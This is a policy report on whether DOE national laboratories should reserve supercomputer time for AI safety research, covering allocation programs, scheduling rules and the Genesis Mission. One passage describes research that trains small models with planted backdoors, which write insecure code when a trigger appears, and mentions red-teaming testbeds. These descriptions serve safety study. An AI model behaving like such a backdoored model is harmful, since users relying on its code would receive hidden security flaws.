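# Reserved AI Safety Compute at National Laboratories and Its Competition with Science and Defense

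## The laboratories, their supercomputers and the idea of a safety reserve

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories, the oldest of which grew out of the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. Their research ranges from particle physics to power grids, and a few of them house some of the fastest supercomputers in the world. Researchers use these machines to simulate fusion plasmas, new materials and nuclear warheads, and increasingly to train and run AI models. A safety reserve would set aside part of this computing capacity, or compute, which is measured in chips or hours of use, exclusively for AI safety research. Such research studies whether AI systems behave as their developers intend and how to make them do so. The reserve would compete for chips with science and defense, the two purposes for which DOE bought the machines.

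### Open science and nuclear weapons

The Office of Science, the part of DOE that does open, unclassified research, oversees 10 of the 17 laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science*. Contractors manage them as federally funded research and development centers, meaning the government pays for the laboratory and an outside organisation runs it and employs the staff. For example, UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the non-profit Battelle, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. A contractor would therefore carry out any federal promise of compute under its own operating rules.

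The DOE Office of Science funds research grants and large facilities, including supercomputers, that outside scientists can apply to use. It allocates hours on the largest open machines through three award programs, INCITE, ALCC and director's discretionary time. In its *FY 2027 Request Narrative BIB*, the office requests $7.14 billion from Congress for fiscal year 2027, 13.5 percent less than the $8.25 billion of the year before. Congress need not follow the request, and the total also covers accelerators and building repairs, so it is only a rough guide to how much slack the computing centers will have.

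The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. Its three laboratories are Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. The United States has not exploded a nuclear device in a test since 1992, so NNSA relies on simulation to judge whether aging warheads would still work, and that is why it owns some of the largest computers in the country. Its budget has run at roughly three times that of the Office of Science in recent years, with most of the money going to the weapons themselves. (The remaining four laboratories answer to DOE's offices for energy technology and for cleaning up old weapons sites.)

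A supercomputer's owner doesn't always show what the machine is used for. Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, is getting two new machines. According to the science-policy bulletin of the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Mission will replace Crossroads, the current computer for weapons calculations, while Vision will be used for research on materials, nuclear science and energy as well as national security. Vision will therefore do much the same work as a machine at an open laboratory.

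### The machines

TOP500 ranks supercomputers every June and November by their speed on Linpack, a test that involves solving one enormous system of linear equations. Speed is measured in exaflops, or quintillions of calculations per second. In November 2026 the Chinese machine LineShine ranked first, followed by the DOE machines El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists El Capitan at 1.809 exaflops. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) counts five systems above one exaflop, including Frontier and Aurora.

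DOE's newer purchases are mostly for AI, and their makers give their size in GPUs, the chips that do most AI arithmetic. Lux, at Oak Ridge, is the first machine built for the Genesis Mission, the DOE-led program to speed up science with AI. It was live by 20 November (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2025) has also announced Discovery, a successor to Frontier. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, plans two more machines with the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle, according to its October 2025 announcement, *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. NNSA (2026) gave dates for Los Alamos in July.

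| Machine | Laboratory | Part of DOE | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | NNSA | 1.809 exaflops | Running, 2nd in the world |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | Office of Science | Over 1 exaflop | Running, 3rd |
| Aurora | Argonne | Office of Science | Over 1 exaflop | Running, 4th |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | Office of Science | Over 4,000 GPUs; 0.22 exaflops | Running, 14th |
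| Equinox | Argonne | Office of Science | 10,000 GPUs | Announced for delivery in 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | Office of Science | 100,000 GPUs | Announced, no date given |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | Office of Science | Faster than Frontier | Delivery due in 2028 |
| Mission, Vision | Los Alamos | NNSA | Nvidia Vera Rubin chips | Full deployment expected in 2027 and 2028 |

Linpack ranks are misleading for AI. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, as most physics simulations do, while AI models run well on 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which operates the laboratory's open machines, rates Lux at 0.317 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, 20 exaflops in 8-bit and 40 exaflops in 4-bit. El Capitan is about eight times as fast as Lux on Linpack, but that ratio is a poor guide to how the two compare on AI work.

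Totals for the whole department are even harder to interpret. Slides in the Department of Energy's *About the Genesis Mission* put DOE's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaflops (4,000 exaflops) of low-precision compute, drawing about 230 megawatts. Lux delivers about 10 petaflops per chip at its lowest precision, so 4 zettaflops would take about 400,000 such chips. Lux, Equinox and Solstice together come to about 114,000, and the older machines have too few chips to make up the difference, with each chip slower at low-precision arithmetic. The total probably includes machines that are not yet running. Any reserve set as a percentage would therefore have to specify which machines it covers. Five percent of Solstice would be 5,000 GPUs, more than Lux has in total.

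### What safety research does with compute

Much safety research consists of running a model repeatedly and observing what it does, and testing for rare failures takes many runs. Suppose testers want 95 percent confidence that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 tries. Even if they see no misbehavior, they need about 30,000 independent tries, the number *n* at which (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ falls below 0.05. This takes little compute when each try is a short question. When each try is a long task that occupies one GPU for an hour, testing for one kind of misbehavior in one version of one model takes 30,000 GPU-hours. That is 3,750 node-hours (a node-hour is one server for one hour) on a machine like Lux, which has eight GPUs in each server.

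Interpretability researchers feed text to a model, record the numbers that pass between its layers, and look for patterns that correspond to recognisable ideas, often by training a second network to separate the patterns. A model that represents each word fragment as 4,096 two-byte numbers produces about 8 terabytes of recordings per layer for every billion fragments it reads, and researchers want recordings from many layers. A Lux node has a little over 24 terabytes of fast local storage, enough for three layers of such recordings. The work also requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, and companies that sell access to their models over the internet do not normally share them.

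In a third line of work, researchers train a small model to have a fault they have chosen, then check whether a detection method finds the fault or a correction method removes it. In one widely copied design, the model writes sound code unless the request contains a trigger, in which case it inserts a security hole. Because the researchers put the fault there, they know what a method should find, which they never know with a commercial model. The compute demand comes from repeating the training. Testing four faults in five sizes of model, each from five random starting points, takes 100 training runs, plus those for the clean models used for comparison.

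This research has so far needed people to think of the experiments, write the code and read the results, and few people can do it. Automated alignment research hands much of that labor to AI agents, which are models that can propose an experiment, write the code, run it, read the output and try again. Each agent needs chips both for its own reasoning and for its experiments. A laboratory can add agents without recruiting, by starting more copies, as long as it has the compute to run them. A group without that compute therefore falls behind in both research labor and experiments.

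How much a larger allocation would help is disputed, and two objections seem serious. First, returns may diminish. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company and assumes that halving the compute for capability research, the work that makes models stronger, slows it by only about 29 percent. That assumption concerns a different kind of research, but if safety work is similar, doubling a reserve would speed it up by about 40 percent. Second, agents may produce results faster than anyone can check them. If judgment is the bottleneck, extra chips would mostly add to the backlog of unread findings. The case for a reserve is strongest for problems with a measurable answer, such as finding a planted fault, where a program can do much of the checking.

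Agents also need a different kind of access. Traditional supercomputing works in batches, where a scientist submits a job that waits in a queue, runs and ends. An agent needs a model loaded and ready to answer at any moment, for days on end. Lux has scheduling software for both, and the computing facility says the split between them will shift with demand. Scientists also want always-on access, though. NNSA expects the chips in Mission and Vision to serve both simulation and AI agents, so safety agents would compete with other people's agents for the always-on part of the machine.

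### From company pledges to public machines

The idea of a minimum share for safety comes from arguments about AI companies. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning AI systems much smarter than people, over four years. The following year Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a plan for pacing the most advanced AI development. As Gan summarises it, the plan would set minimum compute shares for customers and for transparent safety research, limit which model a company may use for its research, and cap the risk it may run each month.

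These proposals measure different things. OpenAI's was a share of a fixed stock of compute, Bengio and colleagues' concerned budgets, and the AI Futures Project's would set an ongoing minimum for how much of its compute a company uses for safety. Only Bengio and colleagues addressed public funders as well as companies, and none of the proposals concerned a national laboratory. A company takes safety compute from its customers or its own capability research, whereas a laboratory would take it from work such as fusion simulations or weapons calculations.

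There are still decent reasons to try a safety reserve. The laboratories answer to the government, so their results would not depend on the goodwill of the company whose model is under test. They also have staff with security clearances and facilities for classified data, which matters for testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon. The Department of Energy (DOE) already does some of this work. Its *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes experimental systems at seven laboratories, ranging from single processors to hundreds of nodes, and teams that use them to red-team AI models, or attack them to find dangerous behavior. The department calls the testbeds a neutral platform that can hold sensitive data.

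The main difficulty is that companies own the strongest models. Unless they agree to let a laboratory hold the weights, its reserve would be used largely on models that anyone can download. Secure machines make such an agreement easier but do not guarantee it. Another difficulty is deciding what counts as safety research. Gan observes that it is hard to tell apart from capability research, and a laboratory would also have to distinguish it from ordinary science. For example, a project to make an AI chemist more reliable could plausibly count as safety research or as chemistry.

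Britain guarantees compute to its AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models. DOE's descriptions of its machines mention nothing comparable. The testbed page describes red-teaming but no reserved share, and it is probably out of date, since it still refers to the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed in June 2025. Lux is better evidence because it is new and its operators have published how they divide its 3.5 million node-hours a year, with no portion for safety. Half go to the Genesis Mission, and the other half are for paid use by AMD, the chipmaker that co-invested in the machine, and by other public and private partners.

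Gan's model starts from a company that spends 5 percent of its compute on safety. The same share of Lux would be 175,000 node-hours a year, enough to keep 20 nodes, or 160 GPUs, busy day and night. That is also the smallest block of Lux time sold with a six-month commitment, so a safety group with enough money could in principle buy that much already. But its contract would run out after five years at most and leave it no claim on the machine. A reserve would have to keep its share without paying for it, in competition with users who have programs, budgets and in some cases a president's order behind them. Judging by Lux and the testbeds, such a reserve is still only a proposal in the United States.

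## How computing time at the open laboratories is divided

Scientists can use Frontier and Aurora, the two largest open machines, for free if they publish their results. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) runs Frontier, and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) runs Aurora. Without a reserve, a safety group would have to win its time through INCITE, ALCC or a facility director, so the case for a reserve depends partly on how well the group could compete for that time.

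### The three programs

| | INCITE | ALCC | Director's discretionary time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time | Up to 60% | 10 to 30% | Up to 10% |
| Who decides | Directors and senior staff of the two facilities | DOE program managers | Each facility's director |
| Main test | Scientific impact and need for a very large machine | Scientific merit and fit with DOE and national priorities | Usefulness to the facility |
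| Calls | Once a year | Once a year | Open all year |
| Typical award | 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | Small to medium, with a cap on requests | Up to thousands of node-hours |

INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) is the largest allocation program. Under its policies (INCITE, 2024), panels of outside scientists rank proposals by likely impact, and computing staff check whether each team's code is ready for the machine. A committee of facility directors and senior staff then chooses projects, starting from the panels' rankings, and DOE must approve each one. The call for 2027 proposals closed on 15 June 2026, and the winners can start work on 1 February 2027.

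According to INCITE's policies, a quarter to a third of new proposals have historically succeeded. Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar report in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* that the latest round, for 2026, accepted 56 of 122 new proposals, or 46 percent. The median award on Frontier was 700,000 node-hours. Reviewers rated 88 percent of all 142 proposals, including renewals, as meritorious, or about 125. Only 75 received time, so about 50 meritorious proposals received none.

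A team can ask for up to three years, but it has to apply for renewal each year, and reviewers check whether it met its milestones. INCITE renewed 19 of 20 projects for 2026, so a team that keeps to its plan will probably be renewed. Projects it turned down in the past had often changed their scope, which could be a problem for safety researchers, whose questions change whenever a new generation of models comes out.

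INCITE's share of computing time has changed from a minimum of 60 percent to a maximum of 60 percent. The program began in 2004 as a reserve of 10 percent of the DOE Office of Science's computing for outside scientists, and the office planned to give it at least 80 percent of the largest machines. *ASCR Facility Allocation Policy* (Helland, 2009) presented a new range of 60 to 85 percent. *INCITE Overview and Policies* (White, 2012) still listed the share as "at least 60%", but the 2024 edition listed it as "up to 60%". The change has not yet reduced INCITE's share, since it awarded the full 60 percent for 2026. However, DOE could give it 40 percent next year without breaking the rule.

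The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) is named for Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR), the part of the Office of Science that pays for the supercomputers. It runs on an annual cycle from July to June. A working group of ASCR leaders and program managers from across DOE selects the projects, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals*. The call offers 10 to 30 percent of each machine and estimates 20 million node-hours on Frontier for 2026–27, close to the top of that range. Under the policy Helland presented, the head of ASCR sets the percentage after hearing from the facility directors, so one official can change a program's share considerably without asking Congress.

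Responding to national emergencies is one of ALCC's stated purposes. Helland gave the example of the Army Corps of Engineers using DOE machines for storm-surge calculations after Hurricane Katrina. A serious AI incident could plausibly qualify. ALCC time would then help during the crisis but not with the steady work beforehand, and any other emergency would draw on the same pool of hours.

Director's discretionary time mostly goes to newcomers, who use it to adapt their code and collect the performance data they need for an INCITE proposal. Directors can also use it for their facility's strategic goals. At Oak Ridge, an internal council and independent referees review the requests, according to OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?* Discretionary time is probably the quickest way to start a safety program, since a director could do it within the existing rules, but the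 next director could end the program just as easily.

Since 2022, INCITE has reserved 10 percent of its time for researchers who are within ten years of their PhD and have never led an INCITE project. Their proposals go through the same review as all others, and the committee then considers the meritorious ones separately. Berrill and colleagues report 13 such awards for 2026, which took 16 percent of INCITE's time.

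A safety track could copy this design without a new law or a new machine. It would be harder to run, because deciding whether a proposal counts as safety research is harder than checking the date on a diploma. The early-career track also drew many strong proposals, with 33 of 37 rated meritorious. If a safety track with the same merit bar received only three good proposals, most of its hours would go to other projects.

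### What ten percent of Frontier amounts to

Frontier has 9,856 nodes and a year has 8,760 hours, so the machine would supply 86.3 million node-hours if it never stopped. The facilities award less than that, since they have to allow for maintenance, failures and nodes that stand idle between jobs. The awards themselves indicate how much less. INCITE gave out 37 million node-hours on Frontier for 2026, and if that was 60 percent of the total, the total was about 62 million. ALCC's 20 million, taken as 30 percent, implies about 67 million. Between 71 and 77 percent of the theoretical maximum is therefore available to award. With a figure near the lower end:

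9,856 × 8,760 × 0.72 ≈ 62 million node-hours a year

Ten percent of this is 6.2 million node-hours, or almost nine median INCITE awards. One of the larger awards for 2026 gave 1,228,800 node-hours to a team at the University of California, San Diego, that studies a protein on the surface of HIV. The reserve would cover five projects of that size. INCITE has 50 projects on Frontier, and a reserve taken entirely from its pool would use a sixth of their time, enough to displace about eight of them. Berrill and colleagues estimate that an average award is worth several million dollars, so the reserve would be worth tens of millions of dollars a year.

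The reserve is a lot of compute for safety testing. The test described earlier, with 30,000 independent tries of one GPU-hour each, takes 7,500 node-hours on Frontier, which has four GPUs in each node. The reserve would cover more than 800 such tests a year. But Frontier's chips date from 2022, so a try that takes an hour on a newer GPU would take longer there.

The phrase "10 percent of Frontier" is also ambiguous. It could mean 8.6 million node-hours if the baseline is the theoretical maximum, 6.2 million if it is the hours available to award, or 3.7 million if it is INCITE's portion, which is the baseline for the early-career track. A promise that does not specify the baseline could provide less than half the hours its supporters expected.

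### Hours that go back

A project that uses its time too slowly loses some of it. The rules for ALCC's current year are in the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*:

| Date | Share of the award used so far | Cut to the unused balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2026 | Less than 10% | 25% |
| 1 November 2026 | 10 to 25% | 15% |
| 1 March 2027 | Less than 25% | 50% |
| 1 March 2027 | 25 to 50% | 25% |

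Suppose a safety team wins a million node-hours from July and spends the first four months writing its testing software. By November it has used 80,000 hours, so it loses a quarter of the remaining 920,000, or 230,000 hours. By March it has used 180,000 in total and has 590,000 left, and ASCR takes half. The team ends up with 475,000 hours, including those already spent, which is less than half its award. It can ask for an exemption, which ASCR decides case by case.

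INCITE has similar rules, though the percentages it sets for cuts are maximums and the facility discusses each cut with the team. Under ALCF's *Pullback Policy*, a project that has used less than 10 percent of its allocation by 1 September can lose up to 75 percent of the remainder.

These rules make sense for a crowded machine, where unused hours cannot be recovered, and they suit simulations that run steadily all year. But much safety testing comes in bursts because it starts when a new model arrives, and a team waiting for one would appear to be wasting its award.

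ALCC gives unused hours to its other projects, and INCITE's facilities can reassign them to other research teams. NERSC, DOE's third open computing center, in Berkeley, gives 80 percent of its time to the Office of Science's research programs. According to NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*, unused hours go back to the reserve pool of the program that awarded them, so a fusion project's leftover time stays with fusion. If a safety reserve followed NERSC's rule, hours taken from a slow project would go to other safety projects, whereas under INCITE's rule they could go to astrophysics.

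### How the scheduler ranks jobs

After a team receives an award, its jobs still wait in a queue, and software called the scheduler decides which one runs next. The team requests a number of nodes and a length of time for each job, and the job starts when enough nodes are free. Without further rules, this system would favor small jobs, which need only a few free nodes, because a job that needs half the machine would have to wait for thousands of nodes to be free at the same time.

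The facilities therefore give large jobs a head start. In a policy guide written for Titan, an older machine, OLCF explains that DOE requires a large portion of its usage to come from jobs that fill much of the machine. Ezell and Peltz (2024), in *ORNL Site Report & Feature Discussion*, list the limits on Frontier as of September 2024:

| Nodes in the job | Longest run | Head start in the queue |
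|---|---|---|
| 1–91 | 2 hours | None |
| 92–183 | 6 hours | None |
| 184–1,881 | 12 hours | None |
| 1,882–5,644 | 12 hours | 4 days |
| 5,645–9,408 | 12 hours | 8 days |

An eight-day head start places a new large job alongside small jobs that have already waited eight days. Frontier's usage reflects this priority. In 2024, 54 percent of its computing went to jobs that occupied at least a fifth of its nodes.

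Aurora's rules are, if anything, harder on small jobs. ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy* gives larger jobs higher priority, also bases priority on which program awarded the time, and adds a weekly "Big Run Day" when the largest jobs move up the queue. The main production queue accepts only jobs of at least 256 nodes, or 1,536 GPUs, for at most 24 hours, according to ALCF's *Running Jobs on Aurora*. As recently as September 2025, ALCF allowed single-node jobs in production. Small jobs now have a separate queue where they can run for up to seven days, but together they can use at most 512 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes (under 5 percent), and each user can run only two at a time.

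These limits are awkward for automated alignment research. Suppose a group wants to run 200 AI agents for a week, each on its own node. On Frontier's standard queue, each agent would have to save its work, stop and queue again every two hours, or 84 times in the week. A separate queue allows 24-hour runs, which cuts this to seven. On Aurora, an agent could run all week, but one user could keep only 32 nodes busy, because a job in that queue can have at most 16 nodes. If enough colleagues submitted jobs to run all 200 agents, the agents would take up 39 percent of the nodes that ALCF allots to all small, long jobs on the machine.

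Large batches of tests fit much better. A team could pack all 30,000 one-hour tries into a single job that runs on 1,000 nodes for seven and a half hours, which is within Frontier's limits. The job would waste little time as long as its software gave each free GPU the next try. Experiments that train many small models with planted faults also fit well. The mismatch mostly affects agents that run for days, which are the ones that would do research.

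Users can ask for exceptions. A council at Oak Ridge meets weekly to consider requests for longer runs, higher priority or a block of nodes at a set time, according to OLCF's current policy guide. INCITE's latest application form has a new question about on-demand and near-real-time computing. OLCF also now runs an inference service that keeps open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b loaded and ready for queries. Agents that call this service would not need their own nodes for inference, though they would still need them for experiments.

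### Could safety research compete on merit?

If safety research is as valuable as its supporters believe, it should win time in open competition without a reserve. One way to test this is to judge a safety proposal by the programs' own criteria.

AI safety researchers could apply for computing time through INCITE, which does not require DOE funding and accepts applicants working in any country. INCITE welcomes AI projects and can send them to a special panel on data and AI. A team could test a company's confidential model if it published the results, because using proprietary input does not by itself make a project proprietary.

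The harder requirement is that the work must need a machine of this size, because INCITE is meant for runs that a team cannot do anywhere else. A single test of 7,500 node-hours is far too small. A team would need 67 of them to fill even the smallest usual award, and could finish one in about four days on 300 GPUs rented from a cloud company. Berrill and colleagues advise that bundles of independent jobs will probably not qualify if a smaller computer could finish them in a reasonable time. A study of a very large model's inner workings that runs across thousands of nodes would have a much better chance. Safety teams would therefore have a reason to choose projects that suit the machine over more important ones.

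The application schedule is another obstacle. A team that learns of a worrying new model in July has just missed INCITE's deadline. It would apply the following June and start around February of the year after, about 19 months after learning of the model. ALCC is faster, with about five months between deadline and start. Discretionary time is faster still but comes in small amounts.

OLCF bans information about the design or development of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons from its open systems. That rules out many tests of whether a model can help someone build such a weapon, which are among the most important safety tests.

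ALCC is also stricter in requiring that a team already have funding and name a DOE research area and a program manager or sponsor. Projects without the sponsor's input "will not be competitive", according to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC FAQ*. The FAQ lists ten DOE offices as research priority areas, from fusion to fossil energy, and none of them is for AI safety. ASCR and NNSA would be the most natural sponsors for a safety project. DOE can reject a proposal without review if it is unrelated to the department's mission, and it bases its final choice on reviewers' comments and "agency/office priorities", according to the Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*. ALCC is a merit competition among projects that someone at DOE already wants, and the Genesis Mission is now one of the department's high priorities. A safety proposal would do well only after DOE had decided that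 safety was a priority.

Recent awards are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence. OLCF's announcement of the 2026 INCITE awards highlights ten projects. Five of them use AI, for purposes such as designing proteins, predicting the behavior of fusion plasma and modeling materials, and none is about AI safety. Some of the other 65 projects may be about AI safety. Perhaps few safety researchers applied, in which case the awards are little evidence of how reviewers would treat them.

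The application itself may put off smaller groups. INCITE applicants can submit a narrative of up to 15 pages and are expected to show that their code runs well on similar GPUs at the planned scale. Open competitions for public computing tend to favor well-staffed institutions. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71 percent of users on the National Science Foundation's shared computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

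The merit argument holds for some safety research. An established team with a big interpretability study has a decent chance at INCITE, where the 46 percent success rate is high for research funding. The argument holds much less well for urgent tests and for agents that run for days. Even a successful team gets computing time for one year at a stretch, and its award doesn't help the next group.

### The safety priority in the NAIRR pilot

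The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is the closest thing the United States has had to a public computing program with safety among its stated aims. It gives academic researchers access to computers, data and AI models contributed by federal agencies and companies. When the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024, it named safe, secure and trustworthy AI as an early focus, alongside uses of AI in areas such as health care.

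DOE took part in the pilot from the start. Its *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR)* describes "responsible and trustworthy AI resources" and links the department's role to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, including the order's goal of setting standards for AI safety and security. The department contributed time on Summit, Frontier's predecessor, and on a collection of experimental AI chips at Argonne. It also led the part of the pilot for research that needs privacy and security protections. The page does not specify a share of hours for safety.

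Little of that emphasis is visible now. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and OLCF lists Summit among its legacy systems. The pilot kept growing. Allen and Taufer count about 900 research teams and educators supported in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million for an operations center that is planning how a permanent version will run. Allen and Taufer ask whether the permanent resource will reach poorer institutions and serve computing research beyond AI, and do not mention safety. ALCF now describes NAIRR simply as a way to broaden access to AI computing across scientific fields.

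None of these descriptions gives the number of safety projects, so the pilot may have supported many. But because nobody set aside a number of hours for safety at the start, there is no baseline for checking whether safety remained a priority.

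## What the Genesis Mission claims from the same machines

The Genesis Mission already has half of Lux, and it has a stronger claim than any safety group to time on the older machines. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, and DOE's stated goal is to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order did not assign any supercomputer time, and the demand for compute comes from the projects, agencies and companies that have joined since.

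### What the order requires

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), centers on the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that is to combine computing, AI models, scientific data and automated laboratories. The computing, which the order lists first, is to include "DOE national laboratory supercomputers" and secure cloud services, with enough capacity to train large models, run simulations and put trained models to use. The wording covers the weapons laboratories' machines as well as the open ones.

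| Deadline | Date | What the secretary of energy had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available to the mission |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more data |
| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments |
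| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| 1 year | 24 November 2026 | Send the president the first annual report |

The 90-day task was an inventory. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on the program, points out that the order directs DOE to identify resources, not buy them, and concludes that Genesis redirects existing investment. His reading of the order seems right, but DOE had announced Lux, Discovery, Equinox and Solstice a month earlier, so new machines were already on the way.

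The order does not change the INCITE and ALCC shares. It directs the secretary to set priorities and to bring all DOE resources used for the mission into one platform, and it directs participating agencies to use that platform for work on the challenges, as far as their budgets allow. It creates no right enforceable in court, so neither a team that lost hours to a Genesis project nor a Genesis team that failed to get onto Frontier could use the order to obtain computing time. In practice, the order matters because the DOE program managers and facility directors who control ALCC and discretionary time now have a presidential priority to follow.

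### From challenges to projects

DOE drew up 26 challenges for the Genesis Mission. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by IFP, a think tank that broadly supports the program, groups them as eight in basic science, seven on cutting costs, six on national security, three on manufacturing, one on data centers, and one on digitizing old nuclear records. Two of the national security challenges directly concern nuclear weapons. One would use AI to shorten the cycle between designing and producing new weapons systems, and the other would speed up the development and certification of materials for them.

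In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced a wider set of challenges involving other agencies. The set also includes faster design of weapons systems, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). Genesis therefore competes for computing time on both the science and weapons sides of DOE, although the weapons projects would presumably run on classified machines.

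In March 2026, DOE issued a $293 million call for proposals that turned the challenges into research projects. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary for science who runs the Genesis Mission, told Axios that the call drew more than 5,000 proposals, about two and a half times as many as any earlier DOE call (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). In July, DOE chose 278 projects (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4.

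DOE added 12 large projects and six small ones in October. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the total as 297, one more than the sum of the two announcements. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Fewer than 6 percent of proposals succeeded, so thousands of teams went without an award, and some will probably apply for computing time through INCITE or ALCC.

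Most of the projects are small so far. A Phase I award lasts six to nine months and is worth less than $1 million, according to Lockwood, who puts a typical Phase II award at about $5 million over several years. The 12 awards that DOE announced in October are much bigger, averaging about $13 million each and totaling $159 million, and the largest July award gives $60 million over three years to a nuclear energy project. Phase I projects that pass a go/no-go decision can expect another three years, and the rest end, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026). The first cohort's demand for compute may therefore be modest now and grow once the remaining teams scale up their prototypes.

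About 15 federal agencies have joined and committed more than $5 billion. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in compute, model access, tokens (prepaid use of a model) and other help, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. Many of the companies belong to the Genesis Mission Consortium, which Gil said had about 70 organisations in November, up from about 40 in July. Burt gives it more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities, but those are DOE's figures for the institutions taking part in the July awards.

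### How the projects get machine time

DOE promises each Genesis team access to the platform, which includes agent software, companies' AI models and supercomputers at the laboratories and partner facilities. It has not published how many hours come with an award. Some of the time will come from Lux, where Genesis's half is 1.75 million node-hours a year. If all 297 projects shared it equally, each would get about 5,900 node-hours, enough to keep five GPUs busy all year.

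That would be enough for a team that mostly sends questions to an existing model, but far too little for some of the others. One project awarded in October, which MIT leads, will combine AI with lattice quantum chromodynamics, the calculation of how quarks and gluons behave on a grid of points in space and time. Physicists have long used some of the largest supercomputers for this. The median INCITE award on Frontier provides more than 100 times as many node-hours, though each Lux node has more and newer GPUs.

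The larger projects could get more time from ALCC, because a Genesis award comes with the funding and DOE sponsor that ALCC requires. If 30 Genesis teams, a tenth of the total, each won 300,000 node-hours on Frontier, their combined 9 million node-hours would take up 45 percent of ALCC's pool there, without any rule change. A safety group would then compete with every other branch of science for the remainder. Facility directors could also give Genesis teams discretionary time.

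New machines will handle some of the Genesis work. IFP notes that Equinox is already planned for the challenge on cleaning up nuclear sites. Companies are contributing cloud capacity too. Microsoft is contributing $60 million, including $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits for researchers over three years, with the rest in engineering support. Burt calls this a drop in the bucket, but Genesis teams will need less time on the machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne when they can use a company's cloud instead.

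How much these sources relieve the older machines depends on how quickly the projects grow. No public figures show where Genesis teams have run their work so far. The government will have some of this information because the annual reports to the president must cover "shared access to computing resources". If it published computing hours by project, outsiders could see whether Genesis was adding capacity or displacing other users.

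### The companies' share of the new machines

The companies that supply the new machines keep some of the computing time. Lux and Discovery come from a $1 billion partnership with AMD. A DOE official told Reuters that the companies provide the machines and the capital, DOE hosts the machines, and both sides share the computing power (*US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership*, 2025). The official expected many more such deals. Argonne National Laboratory similarly describes its agreement with Nvidia and Oracle as a new model with "shared computing power between government and industry".

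| Machine | Companies | Published terms for sharing the time |
|---|---|---|
| Lux | AMD, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Oracle | Half for Genesis, half for paid use by AMD and other partners |
| Discovery | AMD, Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Shared, no percentages |
| Equinox | Nvidia, Oracle | Shared, no percentages |
| Solstice | Nvidia, Oracle | Shared, no percentages |

Only Lux has a published split. Discovery's may differ, because Discovery is Frontier's successor and scientists will expect to use it through INCITE, as they now use Frontier. The official's remark covered both AMD machines without distinguishing them. *NVIDIA & Oracle Team Up to Build AI Supercomputer*, in the trade publication Supply Chain Connect, describes a model for Solstice that includes industry's investments and use cases, so companies will probably run their own work there.

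The split greatly affects the size of a safety reserve. If Solstice were split like Lux, DOE would control 50,000 of its 100,000 GPUs. A 5 percent reserve would then be 5,000 GPUs if calculated from the whole machine, or 2,500 if calculated from DOE's share. DOE could not promise the larger number without taking more GPUs from its own researchers or getting the companies to agree. It would also have to fit the reserve around Genesis.

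The companies can fairly reply that DOE would have waited longer for the machines without them. Energy Secretary Chris Wright credits the partnerships with bringing new capacity online faster than ever before. Oak Ridge's director, Stephen Streiffer, expected Lux to have about three times the AI capacity of current supercomputers, so even half of Lux would be a gain. But the partnerships leave no capacity unclaimed, because the companies and Genesis divide the machine before a safety group can ask for a share.

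### Where the money comes from

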